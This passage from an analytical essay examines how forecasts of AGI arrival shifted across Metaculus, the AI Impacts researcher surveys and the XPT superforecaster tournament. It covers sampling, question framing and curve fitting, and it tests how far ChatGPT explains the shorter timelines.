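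| Date of forecast | Weak AGI | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet asked |
| Later in 2020 | 2032 | about 2070 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| About the start of April 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 | |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| **30 November 2022** | **ChatGPT** | **ChatGPT** |
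| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | |
| 24 March 2023 | a little over two years away | about ten years away |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 2031 |
| Mid-2025 | May 2027 | July 2032 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Early 2026 | about April 2028 | September 2032 |
| Between May and October 2026 | **September 2027** | **November 2030** |

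The early values come from very few people. According to The Decoder, only about 20 had answered the weak-AGI question at the beginning of 2020.

### The fall of spring 2022

The forecast date for weak AGI stood at 2032 in August 2020, soon after GPT-3 came out, but had drifted 15 years further into the future by October 2021. One reader wondered whether forecasters had grown doubtful because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a post on Astral Codex Ten, reported in April 2022 that the date had "plummeted to 2033" the week before, but warned against making too much of the drop because the date had been there before.

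Four well-known systems appeared that spring:

| Announced | System | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March | Chinchilla (DeepMind) | A language model that beat much larger ones by training on more text |
| 4 April | PaLM (Google) | A very large language model that could explain jokes and solve problems in several steps |
| 6 April | DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | Realistic images from written descriptions |
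| 12 May | Gato (DeepMind) | One network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and move a robot arm |

Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2 came out just before the forecast date fell in April. Gato came out after that, but it may have contributed when the date moved another three years earlier between 21 April and 19 June. It was relevant because a weak AGI has to handle both language and an Atari game in one system.

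Publicity can also explain some of the fall. At about 2 p.m. on the day after the Astral Codex Ten post, the blogger who was logging the forecast recorded a date of November 2032. By 5:34 the next morning, it was February 2032. There was no major AI release in those 16 hours, but many people had just read about the question, and a small number of new forecasts would have been enough to move the date that far. Readers at the time could not tell whether earlier forecasters had changed their minds or people with shorter timelines had joined them.

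The fall did not reverse, though, and by June the date was three years earlier. Because old forecasts lose weight so quickly, later forecasts from calmer users should have moved the date later again within weeks if a brief influx of excited visitors had been the only cause. Some of the change in opinion was probably real, even if the crowd exaggerated its speed.

Forecasts may have started to shorten before any of these systems appeared. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, someone posted a plot of forecasts for the harder question with a straight line through it. One reader saw an upside-down V, with the predicted dates getting later through 2021 and then earlier from about December, and asked what had happened then. Another suggested chain-of-thought prompting, a way of getting language models to reason step by step, which was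 beginning to attract attention, but thought the data too noisy to date the turn to a particular month, since some forecasts made in early 2022 gave later dates than those made in late 2021.

The recorded dates for weak AGI partly support an early turn. They fell from 2047 to about 2042 in the half year before April 2022. But they then fell another nine years within a few weeks, so most of the drop needs to be explained by something that happened in April.

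The same discussion included a cautionary example of extrapolating a forecast. A line through the whole series fell by 5.5 years per calendar year and implied that AGI would arrive on 9 October 2025. A line through the data from 2022 on fell by 16 years per calendar year and implied arrival on 31 October 2023.

### How much of the fall came after ChatGPT

The share of the fall that came after ChatGPT's release depends on the start date we choose. We count "after" as the period from the release to 24 March 2023, which includes ten days of reaction to GPT-4.

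| Question and starting point | Years earlier before ChatGPT | Years earlier after | Share before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI, from October 2021 | 19 | about 3 | 86% |
| Weak AGI, from early April 2022 | 14 | about 3 | 82% |
| Weak AGI, from August 2020 | 4 | about 3 | 57% |
| Harder question, from spring 2022 | 17 | about 7 | 71% |

ChatGPT therefore cannot explain most of either fall. Roser (2023), in *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*, wrote in November 2022 that the harder question's date had already been brought forward by about a decade that spring. The share of the fall that came before ChatGPT looks largest when measured from 2021, when users forecast later dates than they had in 2020.

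The change after ChatGPT looks much larger when measured as a share of the remaining time. On the harder question, the remaining time fell from about 35 years to 18 before the release (roughly half), and then from 18 to 10 in less than five months after it (more than 40%). On the weak-AGI question, the remaining time more than halved after the release, although small changes in a date only a few years away always look large on this measure.

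Little of this shortening happened in ChatGPT's first days. On 9 December the weak-AGI date was 30 October 2027, and the blogger who recorded it thought that if ChatGPT had changed the forecast, it was "not by much". By late March the date had moved a further two years earlier. Too few readings survive to separate GPT-4's effect from the movement in the months before its release.

One commenter on Leong's post disagreed with an argument they had often seen, that people should not revise so late because the well-informed had used such models three years earlier and already knew AGI was possible. The commenter replied that most people had not been in that position. In the commenter's view, news about AGI had sounded as overhyped to outsiders as a cryptocurrency scam, and they had to use GPT-4 to tell that it worked and IBM's Watson had not. Barnett gave the same defense for revising after ChatGPT,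 and it is just as reasonable for Metaculus users who had not tried the earlier models.

### Why weak AGI stayed two years away

The date that users forecast in March 2023 passed without the question being resolved. In the latest Metaculus listing, saved sometime between mid-May and late October 2026, their median forecast was 3 September 2027. Other questions on that page are labelled "resolved", but neither AGI question is.

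When a forecast's median date passes without AGI, that is weak evidence of a mistake, since this should happen to a good forecaster half the time. From March 2023 to early 2026, the community's median date was always about two years away. A forecaster would produce this pattern by giving AGI the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived. With a median 2.2 years away, that yearly chance is about 27%, and the chance of three years passing without AGI is 39%.

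Since 2024, users have become more optimistic about weak AGI than their own earlier forecast implied, even though their median date has slipped by nine months. At the end of 2024 they gave weak AGI a 25% chance of arriving by September 2025, 50% by December 2026 and 75% by October 2029. If we spread the probability evenly between those dates and rule out arrival before July 2026, the median moves to the spring of 2029. A less even spread could make that 2028, which is still later than the users' actual new median of September 2027.

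On the harder question, the median forecast moved from April 2030, in a copy of the page from no later than February 2025, to June 2033 by late October. The same calculation attributes only about half of that change to passing time, so forecasters did lose some confidence in an early date. Lifland also moved his date later during 2025. By the latest listing, the Metaculus median had moved earlier again, to November 2030.

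The wording of the weak-AGI question makes it hard to learn much about AI from the missed date. Developers have little commercial reason to teach a language model to play Montezuma's Revenge. The question also requires a score of about 600 on SAT mathematics from a system that has seen fewer than ten SAT exams. That limit may become harder to meet as models improve, because they train on ever more of the internet, where SAT exams are easy to find. GPT-4 had already scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics and 87.5% on a Winograd-style test, but OpenAI did not disclose its training data, so nobody outside the company could check whether GPT-4 had met the limit.

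Some people noticed this early. One trader bet against weak AGI in the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because of the Atari game and the requirement for a single system. Metaculus's date was 18 October 2025 when that market opened. Under Leong's post, a reader asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft researchers had already seen "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Erich Grunewald answered that users were forecasting the listed conditions, whatever the question was called. David Mathers added that those conditions matter little in themselves and are only proxies for abilities people care about, such as automating all labor.

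The Atari game may not be the main obstacle to weak AGI. In autumn 2025, 62 users of Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) expected that by April 2026 an AI would learn the game in less than half an hour. That was about 18 months before the forecast date for weak AGI, which allows up to 100 hours. The Turing test was uncertain, with the community at 60% when Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* closed.

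Slow AI progress doesn't explain the delay well. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

The March 2023 forecast was probably an overreaction, but it concerned a narrow question. Users seem to have treated "weak AGI" as a general measure of how impressive AI had become, and given too little thought to whether anyone would build and document a system that met the question's specific conditions. They had less excuse than the public for this, because the question page listed those conditions. The question could also resolve quickly once a company took an interest in it, since a credible statement from a developer would be enough.

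### Who forecasts, and how accurate they are

Metaculus's *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that anyone can sign up and forecast without staking money. Users earn scores for accuracy, but those scores give little feedback on a question that may stay open for decades. Roser describes them as people who put effort into forecasting well, not as experts on AI. Some XPT participants thought Metaculus's AI forecasts were biased toward early dates.

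When Roser wrote in November 2022, 315 people had answered the harder question. By the latest listing about 1,900 had, so at least five in six joined around or after ChatGPT's release. Any of the original 315 who never updated their forecasts now have practically no weight in the median. If people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join, the median date can move earlier even if nobody changes their mind. We can't measure from the published medians how much of the fall happened this way, because that requires each user's full forecast history.

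Different groups also answer related questions, and their forecasts can conflict. Metaculus asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and the latest median is 28.1 months. Adding that to the weak AGI date gives January 2030, ten months before the date for the harder question. Readers of Leong's post noticed a similar conflict in 2023. The harder question's robotics requirement may explain some of the gap, since a superintelligence might exist before anyone had shown it assembling a model car. But only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, and their views may differ from those of the 1,900.

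Metaculus has a good record overall but a much poorer one on AI. Vasco Grilo listed its squared errors on yes-or-no questions in a comment under Leong's post. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question would score 0.25.

| Time before the answer | Community prediction, all questions | Community prediction, AI questions | Number of AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the question resolved | 0.092 | 0.198 | 46 |
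| 1 month | 0.112 | 0.205 | 40 |
| 6 months | 0.127 | 0.240 | 21 |
| 1 year | 0.145 | **0.254** | 13 |

The community's year-ahead forecasts about AI were no more accurate than a coin toss. Another commenter, Guy Raveh, had made the same criticism of its AGI forecasts and advised people not to defer to them. But the year-ahead result comes from only 13 questions, and errors on yes-or-no questions over a year are weak evidence about the accuracy of a forecast for a date decades away.

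The weakness may come partly from how Metaculus combines forecasts. Metaculus also calculated a "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to users with better records and corrects for common biases. It scored 0.107 on the same 13 AI questions. If that result holds on more questions, some users did foresee what would happen, but the ordinary median didn't reflect their forecasts. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports that the two methods scored almost the same across all subjects, at 0.122 and 0.127.

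That analysis also found that the community was less accurate on questions where its prediction had moved more, but the correlation was a modest 0.26. Both AGI dates have moved a lot, but it would take a separate test to tell whether they moved too much. When Epoch AI combined several judgment-based forecasts of AGI, it gave Metaculus a weight of 0.23, more than it gave Cotra's forecast and less than it gave Samotsvety's.

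## The surveys of AI researchers in 2022, 2023 and 2024

Metaculus's dates can move because different people join. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, instead chooses whom to ask. Since 2016 it has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences, asking nearly the same questions each time. The respondent counts below come from its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which announces the latest survey.

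| Survey | Whom AI Impacts invited | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences | 352 |
| Summer 2022 | A random half of the authors who published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 | 738 |
| October 2023 | Authors who published in 2022 at any of six venues, including NeurIPS and ICML | 2,778 |
| December 2024 | Authors at top AI venues | 1,580 |

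For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 92% of them. They described the subject only vaguely in the invitation so that people with strong opinions about AI's future would not be especially likely to respond. After a small pilot showed that a $50 reward raised the response rate, they offered it to everyone. About 15% of the people they reached took part, which is normal for a survey of this size.

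### From three answers to a median year

Each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers all tasks, and 774 answered questions about full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers all occupations.

Half of the respondents got what AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing. They gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half got the fixed-years framing and gave the chance that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For other milestones the last figure was 50 years. The difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and AI Impacts kept it so that the results would remain comparable.)

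Either way, a respondent supplies three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to them, the cumulative form of a gamma distribution, which starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises toward 100%. They then average the curves:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

Here $F_i(t)$ is the chance of HLMI within $t$ years according to respondent $i$'s curve, and $n$ is the number of respondents. The survey's median year is the year when $F$ reaches 50%.

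Averaging probabilities handles extreme answers much better than averaging dates would. Some respondents wrote that HLMI or FAOL would never happen, which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years. A single such answer would hugely inflate an average of dates, but in an average of probabilities it counts as roughly zero for every relevant year. These answers still lower the average. If a fifth of respondents say "never", the others must average 62.5% before the combined curve reaches 50%.

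Grace and colleagues give the two framings equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate. The choice matters because, in 2023, forecasts under the fixed-years framing put HLMI twice as far away as those under the other.

### Thirteen years, 48 years and one year

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) moved much earlier, while those for a set of narrower tasks barely changed.

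| Milestone | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Years earlier | Remaining time | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2029 | 2027 | 2 | 7 → 4 | 43% |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2060 | 2047 | **13** | 38 → 24 | **37%** |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2164 | 2116 | **48** | 142 → 93 | **35%** |
| 32 narrower tasks, 50% chance | | | 1.0 on average | | |

AI Impacts summarized the change as a drop of one to five decades in the expected time to human-level performance, but the expected times for HLMI and FAOL fell by almost the same proportion. The time to the 10% date for HLMI fell by a similar proportion, 43%, although rounding to whole years makes that figure imprecise. Researchers in 2023 answered roughly as if each step toward human-level AI would take a little under two-thirds as long as their colleagues had thought a year earlier.

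We can also estimate how strong the evidence would have to be to justify such a change. A straight line between the 10% and 50% dates from the 2022 survey gives HLMI a 33% chance of arriving by 2047. The 2023 survey put that chance at 50%, so the evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 2. The true curve probably lies above the straight line, which would make the ratio a little smaller. This is close to the Samotsvety group's ratio for 2042 and smaller than Cotra's ratio of 3 for 2036, even though the researchers' median moved further than Cotra's.

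The HLMI date moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which makes the 2023 result striking. (AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date as 2059, then revised it to 2060 after improving its code and data cleaning.) The remaining time fell by 16% over those six years and then by 37% in fourteen months. GPT-3 and most of the other well-known language models of the period came out during those six years, so researchers either had expected such progress or were slow to take it into account.

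HLMI, the milestone forecast for 2047, is also a stricter standard than AGI in the sense of AI that can do most cognitive work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called it "a very high bar" because machines must be both better and cheaper than people at every task, including physical ones. AI that could do nearly all office work but couldn't rewire a house would not qualify. The researchers' date for AGI would presumably have been earlier, but AI Impacts didn't ask for one.

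### Why the tasks hardly moved

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked about 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a song that passes for a new one by Taylor Swift, and building a payment website from scratch. Each task got around 250 answers. For the 32 tasks also in the 2022 survey, the median year moved 1.0 years earlier on average. Twenty-one moved earlier and 11 later. If each task had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would have come up about one time in nine.

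Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Researchers expected most of the tasks within ten years, and a date that close can't move very far. If remaining time was $R$ years in 2022 and fell by a fraction $c$ by 2023, the date moved earlier by

$$cR - 1$$

years, where the 1 is the year that passed between the surveys. With $c$ at 36%, a milestone 142 years away moves 50 years earlier and one that is six years away moves by just over one year. The 10% date for HLMI was seven years away and moved by only two years, although the people who gave it were the same ones whose median moved by 13.

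That doesn't account for everything. If the remaining time for the tasks had fallen by 36%, an average shift of 1.0 years would mean they were less than six years away on average in 2022. They were probably further away. In the 2023 survey, six of the 39 tasks were between 12 and 27 years away, and those six alone add almost three years to the average for the whole list. If the 2022 average was nine years, the remaining time fell by 22%, clearly less than for HLMI or FAOL.

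Another likely reason that some of the 11 tasks moved later is that AI could already do them. Scott Alexander found that respondents had given late dates for things AI was already able to do. AI Impacts had kept every task from the 2016 list, even any that its own staff thought AI had since managed, and the gamma curve can't represent a date in the past. If the average respondent doesn't know that AI can already do a task and guesses that it is two years away, the forecast will be 2024 in the 2022 survey and 2025 in the 2023 survey. The date moves a year later even though nobody has changed their mind.

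The mistake is worse than it looks, because AI Impacts counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get an AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to, even if nobody had built the system yet. Researchers who misjudge the present by years can't be relied on for precise dates decades ahead. The mistake may also explain some of the shortening, if ChatGPT showed them what language models could already do, as it did for Barnett.

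The HLMI answers may not have been closely connected to respondents' beliefs about particular abilities. HLMI requires AI to do every task, so it can't arrive before AI can do the last of them. Yet the 2023 respondents put HLMI 24 years away and the solution of a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics 27 years away. The three-year gap is small for forecasts this rough, and different people answered the two questions. But someone who had worked out a date for HLMI by thinking about the hardest tasks would not have put it earlier than the mathematics result.

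Researchers could reasonably bring HLMI forward by 13 years while hardly changing their dates for the tasks if they now expected a shorter gap between the two. GPT-4 could do many different things with one model, so a researcher who had expected each new ability to need its own system could conclude that AI would get from doing most tasks to doing all of them faster than they had thought. Alternatively, the fame of the new chatbots may have affected people's answers to a vague question about AI in general more than their answers about specific tasks such as laundry. We can't tell these explanations apart from the surveys, because AI Impacts did not ask people the reasons for their dates.

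Most respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it than in the first. For the median respondent, who had worked in the area for five years, the second half began in about spring 2021, well before ChatGPT.

### New respondents or new opinions?

AI Impacts surveyed different people in 2022 and 2023, so the results don't show whether any individual changed their mind. In 2023 it also invited authors from three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the journal JMLR. If these authors expected AI sooner than NeurIPS and ICML authors did, the average forecast could have moved even if nobody changed their mind.

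Grace and colleagues tested this by looking separately at the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Where they checked, this group's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample, so the new venues are unlikely to explain much of the 13-year shift.

Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a survey that reached more of them would produce an earlier date. But the effect would be small, because raising their share by 20 percentage points would move the date by only roughly two years.

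Everyone invited to the 2023 survey had published in 2022, and so had almost certainly started AI research before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT therefore can't have drawn excited newcomers into the group, as it could have on Metaculus. It could still have affected who chose to answer, and Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like this may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Grace and colleagues looked for differences between respondents and people who ignored the invitation, and found nothing that would change the results much.

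If the 2023 respondents had simply been more excitable about AI, we would expect their other answers to have changed as well. They mostly didn't:

| Question | 2022 median | 2023 median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that technological progress is explosively fast two years after HLMI | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that AI is vastly better than humans two years after HLMI | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that AI is vastly better than humans 30 years after HLMI | 60% | 60% |
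| Chance that future AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% | 5% |

The average probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome even fell, from 14% to 9%. Respondents had changed their view of when human-level AI would arrive but not of what would happen afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with a general wave of excitement or alarm.

The extinction estimates also show that not every answer in these surveys depends heavily on wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 survey asked about outcomes of this kind in four differently worded questions, and the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. Dates are much more sensitive to wording, but the HLMI forecast shortened even when the choice of framing made a drop harder to find. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 answers from the fixed-years framing alone, which gives later dates, with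 the combined answers from 2022. HLMI was still slightly closer, at 34 years away instead of 37. Comparing fixed-years answers in both surveys would almost certainly show a larger drop, since that framing gave later dates in 2022 too.

Grace and colleagues ran a significance test on the fixed-probabilities answers for FAOL. If opinion had not changed, a difference as large as the one they found would occur by chance about once in 200 times. So the shortening between the two surveys was very probably real. Its size in years is less certain, particularly for FAOL.

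### How far the dates depend on the analysis

The year 2116 lies beyond the range that half the respondents were asked about. In the fixed-years framing, the most distant question about occupations concerned the next 50 years, which in 2023 meant up to 2073. Later dates depend on how the gamma curve continues. The 2022 date of 2164 was even further outside the range. A different type of curve fitted to the same answers could give quite different dates, so the 48-year difference between the two extrapolations doesn't mean very much. The HLMI forecast is better supported, because its 2023 median of 24 years falls within the 40 years that people were asked about.

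*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) used the 2023 data to re-examine curve fitting and other choices in the analysis. AI Impacts published it, and Ben Weinstein-Raun, who had worked on the original survey, introduced it in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* as an improvement on the earlier method. The code is open source, so readers can try other choices.

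Another choice is how to combine the respondents' answers. Grace and colleagues take the mean of everyone's probabilities, but one can also take the median. Suppose five researchers give HLMI by 2047 chances of 95%, 90%, 30%, 10% and 5%. The mean is 46% and the median is 30%. If the middle researcher then moves from 30% to 60%, the mean rises only to 52%, while the median doubles to 60%. The mean gives weight to extreme answers, while the median depends on the middle one, so it can change sharply when opinion is split. Neither is obviously correct, but a comparison between surveys has to use the same one for both years, as AI Impacts did.

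Adamczewski also combined HLMI and FAOL into a single forecast. The gap between them, more than 60 years in all three surveys up to 2023, is probably due mostly to how AI Impacts asked the questions. It told respondents to assume no major disruption to science when it asked about HLMI, but not when it asked about FAOL. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The largest group of answers, 91 in all, was for computing and mathematical jobs, which means many AI researchers were thinking about work much like their own.

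Combining the two questions stops people from picking the date they prefer. A journalist who reports that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 is leaving out the answers to another question that means almost the same thing. Combining the questions matters less for measuring the change, because both dates moved earlier by about the same proportion and a combined forecast would have shortened too.

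Adamczewski's last change was to show how much respondents disagreed. In Grace and colleagues' graph, the band around the 2023 forecast is narrower than the one for 2022 because more people answered, which made the average more precise, and not because researchers agreed more. Individual forecasts still ranged from a few years to never. Respondents seem not to have realized how much they disagreed. When asked how far their own view of HLMI's timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

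None of this directly tests the 13-year shift, because the reanalysis covers one survey and the shift is a difference between two. To test it, someone would have to process the 2022 answers the same way. The checks on the sample and the framings are better evidence that opinion changed.

### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024, about fourteen months after the previous survey, and published the results in September 2026. AI Impacts calls the 2024 survey the largest conducted at the time, but it had 1,580 respondents, fewer than the 2023 survey.

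The title of the announcement describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that expected dates had moved earlier again. But the title doesn't show how far the forecasts for HLMI or FAOL moved, or whether "sooner" is relative to 2023 or to the first survey in 2016.

Unlike the headline forecast, the forecast for at least one milestone moved later. According to Todd, the 2024 respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics in about 2054, some four years later than the 2023 respondents had. But a single task is a poor guide to the rest. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for a third of the comparable tasks moved later, even though the HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier. Timelines therefore probably continued to shorten, but there is no good reason to think that they shortened as fast as in 2023.

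## Superforecasters who expected AGI late

Unlike most AI researchers, superforecasters have had their forecasts scored, though mainly on subjects other than AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the XPT. The superforecasters expected AGI much later than Metaculus users, Samotsvety or Cotra did.

### Four months of argument

From June to October 2022, participants made forecasts on many questions about AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. They worked in teams, argued in writing, revised their numbers, and summarized the main arguments on each question. The institute paid them for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

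Nobody could check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay participants for accuracy. For dates after 2030, participants therefore also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and earned more the closer they came. This method, called reciprocal scoring, is based on some evidence that people who predict others' views well also forecast well over short periods. But it may also reward people for being familiar with the other participants. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting each other's answers, and noted that superforecasters are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together.

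The experts were not a neutral standard either. Many worked on biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general, not on AI. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including ideas about AI.

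### Two questions about AGI

One question asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. The other asked for the date of "advanced AI", a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. These conditions are harder to meet than those in Metaculus's weak AGI question and easier than those in its harder AGI question.

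| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | **1%** | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Median year for advanced AI | **2060** | 2046 | 2046 |

About 30 superforecasters answered each question, but only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question and nine the other, so the experts' column means little. On the day the tournament closed, Metaculus users expected their harder version of AGI by 2040. The superforecasters expected the easier version 20 years later. A straight line between the superforecasters' answers for 2050 and 2100 puts Bostrom's affirmation at about 2077.

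The superforecasters knew that other forecasts were getting shorter. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, one team cited Cotra's new date, the latest AI Impacts survey and the shorter timelines on Metaculus, but it thought Metaculus users were underestimating how hard it would be for one system to do many different things. Other teams argued that AI might need new breakthroughs, or that nobody would bother to build a system with exactly the four required skills.

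Over the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' medians for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' medians grew by 35%. The superforecasters may have converged because they shared arguments, or because a scoring rule paid them to guess what the others thought.

### Their estimates in Cotra's model

Several XPT questions concerned the price of compute, spending on training and the efficiency of algorithms, all of which Cotra's biological anchors model needs. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, replaced Cotra's figures with the superforecasters' medians:

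| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on that run doubles every | 2.5 years | **8.4 years** |
| Compute needed for a given result halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

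The first difference comes mostly from the wording, since Cotra used the discounted prices large companies pay and the tournament question used retail prices. The difference in spending growth had the largest effect on the result. The superforecasters' figures imply that the largest training run of 2050 would cost about $300 million. Many had started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier, while Cotra had asked how much a company would pay if it expected to build a transformative system. The superforecasters expected faster progress than Cotra only on algorithms, although their question covered only image classifiers.

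| Chance that training a transformative model is affordable | Cotra's inputs | Superforecasters' medians | Their most aggressive inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 8% | **3%** | 6% |
| By 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% |
| By 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% |

Even with the lowest prices and the highest spending and efficiency that the typical superforecaster thought plausible, the model gives lower probabilities than it does with Cotra's best guesses. With the superforecasters' central estimates, Hadshar put the median at about 2090. The institute's post on timelines gives about 2080, but 2090 fits better with the model's probabilities of 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100.

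The exercise kept Cotra's estimate of how much compute a transformative system needs, because the tournament had not asked about it. So the 3% shows how much later Cotra's model would put TAI if the superforecasters were right about money and hardware, not what they themselves believed about 2030.

The difference in inputs accounts for only a small part of the superforecasters' disagreement with Cotra. In a survey after the tournament, they gave transformative AI a 3.8% chance by 2070, while the model gave 35% with their own inputs. With Cotra's inputs it gives roughly 59%, if we interpolate linearly between its figures for 2050 and 2100. Switching from her inputs to theirs divides the odds by 2.7, and their direct answer implies odds another 14 times lower. They must also have doubted something else in her argument, such as the compute requirement or the step from affordable compute to a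 transformed economy.

The superforecasters' definition was looser than Cotra's, so it can't explain why their forecasts were later. Their survey counted any year in which the world economy grew by more than 15%. Cotra's standard was an economy that doubles every two and a half years, which requires growth of about 32% a year.

The superforecasters' spending forecast was wrong almost as soon as they made it. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, cost about $50 million, already more than the $35 million they expected for 2024. OpenAI had not published that cost, and a commenter on Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* defended the forecasts as low but not ridiculous for the summer before ChatGPT. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as compute. The superforecasters' median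 for the largest training run of 2030 was only about $100 million, which was a poor forecast even without ChatGPT.

Hadshar, who worked for the institute, thought Cotra's forecasts would be more accurate on prices and spending, and the superforecasters' more accurate on algorithms. With a mixture of their inputs, the model gave a 53% chance by 2050, slightly more than with Cotra's original inputs.

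### A survey on both sides of ChatGPT's release

The follow-up survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023. Participants answered alone and without payment for accuracy.

| | 78 superforecasters | 58 or 59 experts of all kinds | 23 AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | **13%** | 25% | 20% |
| TAI by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| Economic growth above 15% in some year by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

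The last two rows describe the same event, and the last row allows 30 more years for it, yet all three groups' median probability was lower for the longer period. The median could not have been lower if every forecaster had been consistent. Superforecasters' answers about AGI also conflicted. Only 26% gave it at least an even chance by 2070, but 38% agreed that it "will arise within the next 50 years".

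ChatGPT came out during the survey period, but these figures can't show what effect it had. The published medians combine answers from before and after the release, and most of the questions were new. A straight line through the superforecasters' tournament answers implies a 42% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2070, compared with the 13% they gave for AGI in the survey. ChatGPT is unlikely to have made them that much more skeptical, so the change in wording and method probably explains most of the difference. That change could easily hide a real response to ChatGPT.

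The growth question appeared in both the tournament and the survey. The superforecasters' median rose from 2.75% to 3%, while the median for all experts fell from 16.9% to 10%. But only 34 superforecasters and 10 experts had answered it the first time, so the change in who answered affects these medians more than anything forecasters may have learned in between.

The survey is more useful for comparing superforecasters with Samotsvety, because its definition of AGI nearly matched the one Samotsvety used in September 2022. Samotsvety gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years, and the XPT superforecasters gave it 13% within 48 years. Both groups had excellent records on short-range questions, so forecasters with good records can still disagree about AGI.

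The institute did not update the tournament's forecasts after October 2022. The nearest thing to a second round in 2023 comes from Good Judgment, a company that grew out of an earlier forecasting tournament. It had superforecasters review Carlsmith's report on the risk from power-seeking AI. One question was whether by 2070 people could affordably build AI that makes plans, understands its strategic situation and outperforms the best humans at some important tasks. The reviewers' median was 67.5% in September 2022, when they worked alone, and 80% in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release. That increase corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.9. Between those dates, however, the reviewers had debated the questions on a shared platform and other superforecasters had joined them.

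Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that they also gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070. That is three times the XPT superforecasters' figure from a few months earlier.

### The panel of 2025 and 2026

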